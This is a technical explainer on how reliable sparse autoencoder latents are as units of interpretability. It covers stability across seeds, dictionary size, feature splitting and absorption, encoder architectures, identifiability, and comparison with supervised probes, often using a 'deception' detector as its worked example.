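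A predictor of this kind can help a researcher decide which latents to study first. But it only estimates what retraining would show, so high predicted stability shouldn't count as additional evidence for a latent that has passed a retraining test.

### Training changes that raise agreement

The choice of SAE design has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents:

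| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At about 60 active latents, ReLU dictionaries are much more stable than TopK dictionaries but reconstruct less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't explain the whole difference in stability, because the ReLU dictionary with 91 active latents reconstructs almost as well as the TopK dictionary with 32 and is still more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more stable.

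*Position* reports the opposite order on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. The TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for the standard ReLU design. Sixteen random directions in so small a space would average roughly 0.6, so the ReLU dictionaries barely beat chance. The paper connects the TopK dictionaries' success to mathematical conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. But those dictionaries were also set to the exact number of directions active in each example. Nobody knows that number for a real language model, so we can't conclude from this result which design to trust there.

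Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. Among latents that remained in use, the strictly shared portion rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 when 40 were active at a time. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to perhaps 600. They suspect that the penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary dictionary of that size.

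Other changes restrict the directions or their order. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which made dictionaries for image models more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from this design on text. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka design so that every latent has a fixed rank, and reports that this can improve consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. A fixed order partly just sets each latent's position in the list, which matching latents after training can also do.

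Researchers can also select latents for stability directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and scored slightly better on automatic labelling, 0.850 against 0.818. During this final training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

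### When agreement is guaranteed

A procedure can return the same directions every time even if those directions don't represent concepts in the model. The simplest example is a dictionary that consists of the neuron axes. It doesn't depend on a seed, so every axis reappears with a similarity of exactly 1, including those of polysemantic neurons. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, is almost as repeatable. But if a model stores concepts in superposition, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so this method can't recover them all.

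Agreement between runs is informative only to the extent that the runs could have disagreed. Any restriction on the dictionary limits how much they can disagree, whether or not it brings the directions closer to the model's own. *Archetypal SAE* reports that traditional dictionary-learning methods are more stable than SAEs but reconstruct activations less well. Similarly, the latents in the pooled dictionary reappear at a high rate partly because of how the researchers chose them, so that rate isn't independent evidence for them.

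Dictionaries can also agree because they were trained from the same seed without anyone noticing. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in that collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had used these dictionaries to match latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed. Anyone who compares public dictionaries should first check that the seeds differ.

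Repeating the test on a copy of the model with random weights checks whether the agreement between seeds was guaranteed. The GPT-2 latents passed this check, because most of their stability vanished when the weights were random. Neuron axes would fail it, because they are just as stable in a random model as in a trained one.

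## Changing the size of the dictionary

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed doesn't change the number of latents, so a latent can be stable across seeds and still depend on that number. To test for this dependence, researchers train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and track a concept across sizes.

A concept can persist, split or dissolve as the dictionary grows. It persists if one latent keeps nearly the same direction and responds to the same inputs. It splits if several narrow latents replace a broad one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as occurring when the set of inputs that activate the broad latent is roughly the union of the sets that activate the narrow ones, and those sets hardly overlap. The concept dissolves if its inputs are scattered over latents with no recognisable connection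 to it.

If a feature persists or divides when the dictionary changes size, that fits the claim that the model represents the concept. If the feature dissolves, that is not conclusive evidence against the claim, because the dictionary's training objective can break up a concept that the model does represent.

### Why sparsity favours merging and splitting

Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. If both properties have strength 1, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ with six latents and only $1.41\lambda$ with nine. The combined latent has a value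 of $\sqrt{2}$ because its direction has length one.

The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, although it has no latent for "blue" and the model treats colour and shape separately. Representing every combination of ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so the problem tends to grow with dictionary size.

Splitting can also lower the loss when there are no subtypes to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues with artificial data that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found something close to dissolution in GPT-2. The dictionary spread one property, which of two positions a name occupied in a sentence, over at least ten latents,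 each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

Splitting also does not show that the model lacks the general concept. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, may split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so this split could occur whether or not the model groups the three together.

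### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary may contain information that a smaller one lacks, or it may describe the same information differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases with a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

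Stitching first adds one latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries new information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The latent, or a group of related latents, then replaces its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, adding latents below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. Adding them all reduced the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%. When two dictionaries had the same size, only 6% of latents lacked a match, so ordinary variation between dictionaries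 explains little of the difference.

One of the new latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was only 0.29 higher. A concept's absence from a small dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

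The remaining latents mostly represent information the smaller dictionary already covers. Swapping them in almost always reduces the number of active latents. Some closely resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble the latents for "blue" and "square".

The 0.7 threshold is specific to these dictionaries. On Gemma, latents stopped being useful additions at a similarity of about 0.4, and the researchers chose both thresholds after exploring the data. Anyone who applies the method to another model should therefore measure the change in error for a sample of latents before relying on cosine similarity.

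### Taking a latent apart

If large dictionaries merge concepts, the merged concepts should be separable. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby decomposed into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

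To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which supports the view that the latents in large dictionaries are partly combinations of those in small ones.

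This evidence is limited because the four wrong answers were labels of random latents, so even a rough decomposition could identify the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the rest could include a component specific to Einstein. A latent for Einstein might well overlap with "scientist" because the model itself builds the concept that way. The decomposition shows that the latent can be divided, but the model may still use the combination as a unit.

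### Absorption

The meta-latent for words starting with E suggests why feature absorption happens. If the "Einstein" latent already indicates that the word starts with E, a general "starts with E" latent doesn't have to be active on it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and studied it by asking models for the first letter of a word, a task that suits the purpose because the right answer is always known.

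They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations and looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope. At layer 3, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's active inputs that contain the concept, with recall, the share of inputs containing the concept on which it is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

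As in the earlier example, the main latent did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but its value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only the part of it that did not lie along the probe's direction had little effect. The "short" latent therefore supplied the first letter as well as the word.

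Absorption lowers the training loss. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ a perpendicular direction for "short", so that the word "short" produces the activation $d_1 + d_2$. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | $d_1 - \delta d_2$ | $d_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
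| Specific latent | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, because

$$(1 - \delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2$$

But the sum of the two values falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. In the toy experiment, the general property occurred in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is then $0.05(2 - \delta) + 0.20$, which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If the decoder columns must have length one, the specific latent's value has to rise to 1.41, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to 0.27. The trained dictionary did absorb the general property. A BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty, did the same in a similar experiment, since each inactive latent leaves room for another to be active.

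Training can also favour the general latent over the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), which uses "absorption" for this case too, considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Suppose that $k$ members are present and each adds a part of size $\alpha$ to a shared direction. Separate latents cost about $\lambda k$ in sparsity, while a single family latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of about $\alpha^2 k$. The costs are equal when

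$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

and a higher penalty favours the family latent. With three members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the change comes at 0.375. A comparison between sizes should therefore keep sparsity about the same, or it will mix two effects.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at words for which the probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if removing one particular latent damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other, and if that latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right. If the probe is right about 1,000 words starting with S and 80 of them count as absorbed, the rate is 8%.

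They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. These rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent is only weakly active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) broadened the measure to include both cases, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

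Matryoshka dictionaries, with their nested design, greatly reduce absorption on the broader measure. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates the difference with a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary 1,000-latent dictionary, its counterpart was silent on "Lily", which had acquired its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent as well as a general one that remained active on the name. The paper also compared dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active at a time:

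| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened for every design as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly for Matryoshka. Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train, and they often lost their advantage over other designs when more than 200 latents were active.

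These results are strong evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective. They are weaker evidence that the model has the hierarchy a Matryoshka dictionary displays, because the design pushes general concepts into the early latents. Absorption is also still possible with this design. If "female words" and "Lily" both fall within the smallest nested dictionary, nothing in the objective prevents one from absorbing part of the other.

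### Scoring a family of latents

A concept may split across several latents without being lost, so a fair test tracks the whole group of latents that covers it at each dictionary size. To choose this group, Chanin and colleagues rank latents by their weight in a sparse probe, add them one at a time, and count an added latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, this rule grouped a latent for lowercase "l" with one for capital "L". *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same 0.03 threshold and counts a first letter as represented only if F1 exceeds 0.4.

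The family is active when any of its members is. With invented numbers for a "deception" concept, a report might look like this:

| Dictionary size | Best latent: precision | Best latent: recall | Latents in family | Family: precision | Family: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 65,000 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

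The family covers the concept equally well at every size, though someone who looked only at the best latent would think the concept was dissolving. If the family's recall had fallen to 0.30, or if the family had needed 200 members, the claim would have failed the test. Precision and recall need separate columns because labels written from top examples can hide poor recall. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in very sparse dictionaries, and the reverse in less sparse ones.

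The rule will usually leave out latents that absorb a single word, since each adds too little to F1. The absorbed words then lower recall, and the absorption rate indicates how much of the loss they explain. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. It averages only over letters for which the probe's own F1 exceeds 0.6, so that a dictionary isn't penalized for missing information that the probe can't reliably find in the activations either.

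A sceptic can object that a family chosen afterwards can always be found. Suppose that a dictionary has 65,000 latents, each active on a random 0.5% of inputs, and that a researcher has 200 examples of deception and 200 of honesty. About 24,000 latents will be silent on all the honest examples, because $0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$. Around 120 of these will be active on any given deceptive example. The researcher could easily choose 100 that together cover all 200 deceptive examples, with perfect precision and recall, although none has anything to do with deception. On new examples, that family would be active

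$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

of the time, whether or not anyone was lying.

As a safeguard, the researcher should fix the selection rule, the maximum family size and the pass marks before looking at any results, and score the family on examples not used to choose it. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the words and evaluated them on the other 20%. The held-out examples should differ in content as well as wording. A family of latents for "short", "sugar" and "seven" would do well on new sentences containing those words but fail on "silver". For deception, the researcher could hold out whole situations, such as every example about fraud. She should apply the same rule to a frozen-encoder baseline at each dictionary size.

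## Changing the architecture: the model's units or the analyst's choice

Replacing a ReLU dictionary with a TopK one changes the rule for when a latent activates, whereas changing only the seed or size does not. If the two designs divide the same activations differently, at least some of the divisions come from the dictionary's design. Comparing them therefore helps test the strongest claim about a concept, that it is one of the categories the model itself uses to divide its inputs.

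### What each encoder can pick out

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the last step of an encoder as a projection. The encoder computes a list of raw values $v$, one for each latent, and replaces it with the nearest list in an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For ReLU, the allowed set contains every list without negative values. For TopK, a list must also have at most $k$ nonzero values. If the raw values are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, ReLU returns $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and TopK with $k = 1$ returns $(2, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection that switches each latent on or off. With a threshold of 0.8, it also returns $(2, 0, 0)$.

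The allowed set limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, and therefore which concepts can have a latent of their own:

| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits | Concepts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Those that lie between others |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from a centre | Those that lie at different angles and need equally many latents | Those that need more than $k$ latents |

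Suppose a model stores temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU latent that is active on "mild" must also be active on "cold" or "hot". If the three are equally common, its F1 score for "mild" is at most 0.67. Angle alone cannot separate them either, since all three lie in the same direction. A dictionary could still carry the information in a single latent whose value rises with temperature, but a researcher looking for a "mild" latent would not find one.

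Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster nearer the centre that no straight line could separate. A latent would score 0.5 if it covered the whole of one concept and two others of the same size. TopK latents did rather poorly on both clusters.

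In another experiment, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK dictionaries explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

The researchers then designed an encoder, SpaDE, without these two limitations. Each latent is active on inputs near its own reference point in activation space, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had latents with perfect F1 scores for both clusters in the plane, and for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On DINOv2, an image model, its best latents matched the ten image classes better than the best latents of the other designs did.

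SpaDE also struggles with concepts that occur together. In these experiments, the concepts excluded one another, as parts of speech do, but a language model's activation usually combines several. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove that reference points covering such combinations can't also lie close to the separate concepts. For example, a point near "blue square" describes the pair rather than either concept alone. When they trained SpaDE on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard designs.

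### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts take a continuous range of values. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", changed only the number, and recorded the activations at layer 19. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. The researchers call these shapes manifolds and describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

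To check whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers moved an activation step by step along the curve connecting the average positions of neighbouring values. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This experiment did not depend on an SAE, so it is separate evidence that the shape affects the output.

A dictionary can describe a curve in different ways. It captures the curve $\mathcal{M}$ if one small group of latents, $S^*$, reconstructs every point on it:

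$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

The group may have no more latents than there are dimensions in the flat space containing the curve (two for a circle). Alternatively, the latents can tile the curve, each covering one stretch. These stretches may barely overlap, as when each weekday has its own latent, or they may overlap so much that many redundant latents are active at each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

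They trained five dictionary designs on the Llama activations: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For each concept, they selected latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape's variance the group explained. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the group had more latents than the shape had dimensions, so the dictionaries had not captured the shapes compactly. When the concept was the year, most dictionaries had some latents that followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that followed the decade, so neither kind represented the year on its own.

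The designs also divided the space around the weekdays differently. TopK produced wedges, while the L1 design produced straighter boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues compared whole dictionaries using optimal transport, which pairs the items in two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Across designs, decoder directions matched only weakly, and activity on random text matched only slightly better. But for inputs from a single concept, the inputs' positions relative to one another were very similar across dictionaries.

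Part of this agreement is guaranteed because, as the paper points out, a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, however it divides them. The red-green-blue and yellow-cyan-magenta dictionaries described earlier would agree about the positions of colours for that reason alone. The comparison is good evidence that individual latents depend on the dictionary's design, but it is weaker evidence than the steering experiment that the shape belongs to the model.

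Latents that tile a curve can be hard to find because neighbouring tiles needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using a model from physics that separates direct links between latents from indirect ones. Both joint activity and its absence are informative, since latents that jointly capture a shape tend to be active together, while tiles such as "Monday" and "Thursday" tend to exclude each other. On three known concepts, this method grouped the latents correctly and decoder similarity did not, although the test used only three latents per concept. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method also suggested a shape for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of joint activity less clear.

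### When the data allow only one dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective fix it, apart from the order of its latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use an approximate version. Two dictionaries with decoders $D$ and $D'$ and encoders $f$ and $f'$ count as nearly the same if some reordering $\Pi$, which may also flip signs, gives

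$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \varepsilon_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon_z$$

Two encoders can share the same directions but activate different latents for the same input, so comparing directions is not enough. Suppose a dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$, and two latents are active at a time. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two directions, and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Nelson and colleagues build a general case of this kind and prove that, for any encoder, another one reconstructs equally well with different latents active. They prove that such dictionaries exist, but not that training usually produces them.

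The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, a classical result is that if the spark exceeds $2m$, an activation has at most one exact description with $m$ active latents. The four directions above fail this condition because any three directions in a plane are dependent, and two active latents require a spark above four. In 768 dimensions, 4,096 random directions easily meet the condition for 40 active latents, because their spark is 769 and only needs to exceed 80.

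But real dictionaries leave some reconstruction error, which can hide the difference between two descriptions. A stricter classical guarantee requires every pair of directions to have an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. With $k = 40$ active latents, the limit is 0.013. No set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can meet it, because at least one pair must have a similarity of 0.033 or more. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the description might still be unique, but showing that would require a different argument.

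Nelson and colleagues therefore ask only about combinations of latents that actually occur. Their main condition is

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for the latents active on any two inputs taken together. It means that a large change in the latent values must produce a large change in the activation. The directions $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$ have a similarity of 0.8. Raising one value by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the list of values by a squared length of 2, but the activation by only 0.4.

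They prove that two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent values if this condition holds and three others do too:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- Within each combination, the values vary freely instead of moving in step.

The last condition replaces an assumption that was too weak. The researchers found the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they translated the proofs into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They consider violations of the new condition unusual. One would occur if a combination of $k$ active latents described fewer than $k$ independent quantities. Dilution seems to be such a case, since many redundant latents describe a position on a simple curve. If dilution is common in language models, the theorem may not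 cover the concepts that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

### Making TopK more consistent

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to TopK. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, so one latent can represent two opposite concepts, one with positive values and the other with negative values. A penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. Finally, the encoder takes five steps instead of one, correcting its first estimate of the latent values.

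They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time, on artificial data with known directions and on Pythia-160M. Overlap in this table is the number of latents active in both dictionaries, after matching, divided by the number active in either:

| Design | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: error |
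|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The full design is almost perfectly consistent on artificial data. On Pythia, it has the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap between dictionaries in which latents are active. Two TopK dictionaries share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input (an overlap of 0.398), and AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Most of the improvement on the language model therefore comes from allowing negative values. The penalty did better on DINOv2, where it raised overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

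Accuracy at detecting chosen concepts was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs, so a researcher who compared them only on that benchmark would miss the differences in consistency.

Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is closer to what the model uses. Nelson and colleagues treat consistency as a minimum requirement and don't claim to recover the true concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose a simple encoder, similar to one of the model's feedforward layers, because a more powerful method might recover features that the model can't access. The five-step encoder is less similar to those layers, so even if it became perfectly consistent on real activations, one would still have to check that the model uses the features it finds.

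### Whether a model has its own list of concepts

Researchers disagree about what a successful dictionary lists. The most ambitious view is that its entries approach the features the network really has. Cunningham and colleagues hoped to recover these features, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are built. Their best argument is that training a dictionary does not use its directions' effects on the model's output, so if a latent's effects fit its label, the fit wasn't built in. They say they are agnostic about whether models are composed of features, but they think that finding similar features in different models favours the idea.

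Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a more general realism. They argue that a network that generalises must have learned some structure in its data, so it contains an explanation that researchers' own explanations can match. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited before they could detect them. They don't assume that features are directions, so one can believe that a model has definite concepts while doubting that any SAE lists them.

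A more modest view treats a dictionary as a useful decomposition. Bricken and colleagues require that people can understand when each latent is active, that its effects on later layers fit that understanding, and that the latents together account for much of what the layer does. Two different dictionaries could meet all three requirements. A dictionary that meets them is good enough for discovering unknown concepts, the use *Position* recommends, if researchers check each discovery by other means. Hindupur and colleagues likewise expect no single design to be best for every purpose.

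Nelson and colleagues object that if two dictionaries propose different mechanisms, they can't both be right. This objection is serious against the claim that latents are steps in the model's computation, but weaker against using them only to describe activations, since a "red" latent plus a "green" one can correctly describe the same point as a single "yellow" latent.

Bhalla and colleagues instead hold that geometry, such as the circle of weekdays, belongs to the model, while the division into latents is largely the analyst's choice. This would explain why individual latents change with the seed or the design while some of the subspaces they span reappear, and why a latent can be hard to label apart from its group. The view is most convincing for concepts that vary continuously, and the researchers chose examples of this kind. It gives less reason to doubt a latent for a concept that is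 either present or absent.

A latent may also have a poor label because there is no word for the concept it represents. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and proposes new words for those that existing language doesn't fit. If the premise is right, labeling such a latent with a familiar word would misdescribe the model. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word that lets a user control the length of a model's responses. This is evidence that new words can work, but not that models have concepts humans lack, because people already understand length.

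Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture nearly the opposite, that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they present mechanistic interpretability as depending on this. The two positions can be reconciled if people can learn the missing concepts. In practice, it is hard to tell an unfamiliar concept from a meaningless mixture. One of the neurons Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It would be easy to invent a word for that combination, but the word is justified only if it is useful, for example if it helps researchers predict the neuron's behaviour and effects on inputs that nobody used to define it.

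### What agreement between designs can add

If ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries all contain a family of latents that detects deception on new examples, the finding is less likely to depend on flat boundaries, wedges or a fixed number of active latents. But all three reconstruct activations as weighted sums of directions and reward having few latents active. If sparsity favours a combined latent such as "blue square", it may do so in every design.

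The fair unit of comparison depends on the claim. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing individual latents, groups of latents and whole dictionaries, because each comparison can give a different answer. If the claim is about a family of latents, the researcher can score families across designs the same way as across dictionary sizes. A latent's absence from one design is weak evidence against the concept, since that design may be unable to isolate it.

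Methods that drop the shared assumptions would test more:

| Method | Assumption it drops | What it may still share with the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| A different encoder | The shape of the regions | Weighted sums of directions, sparsity, the same activations |
| Principal component analysis | Sparsity | Weighted sums of directions, the same activations |
| A supervised probe | Sparsity and reconstruction | Usually a single direction, perhaps the same examples |
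| Averages along a range of values | Sparsity and a direction for each value | The researcher's choice of concept and examples |
| An intervention | That activity alone reveals use | The direction or curve, if a dictionary supplied it |

For deception, a researcher could write examples that range from harmless exaggeration to fraud, average the activations at each level, and move an activation along the resulting path. If the output changed gradually in the expected way, a graded representation would be plausible even if different dictionaries divided the range at different points. Length, topic and vocabulary would have to stay constant across the examples, because otherwise the path might reflect changes in one of those instead of deception.

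## Comparing a latent with a supervised probe

A supervised probe doesn't rely on sparsity or reconstruction, so comparing it with a latent tests whether a finding depends on those parts of dictionary training. If a probe detects deception much better than any latent, the activations contain information about deception that no single latent carries. If a latent's output matches the probe's on new examples, the latent is less likely to be an artefact of the dictionary.

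### Running the comparison

For a "deception" latent, the procedure would be:

1. Collect examples of deception, and negatives that include near-misses such as honest answers after an instruction to deceive.
2. Divide them into three sets, keeping all examples of one situation in the same set.
3. Train the probe on the first set.
4. Use the second set to choose the best latent, or family of latents, and to fix the thresholds.
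5. Compare accuracy, errors and directions on the third set.
6. Repeat the comparison on data that differ in some systematic way, such as subject or format.

The usual probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation values into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A simpler method subtracts the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive examples and uses the difference as the direction.

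A latent and a probe with equal accuracy may respond to different things. Suppose each is right on 90% of 400 test examples, so each makes 40 errors. If the errors were independent, about four would coincide. If 35 coincide, the two probably respond to the same property, or the labels of those 35 examples are wrong. The trained dictionary's best latent also needs a baseline, because the best latent in a dictionary with frozen random directions can do nearly as well on this kind of test.

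### Control tasks

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, if an activation records only which word is present, a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the model never groups words by part of speech.

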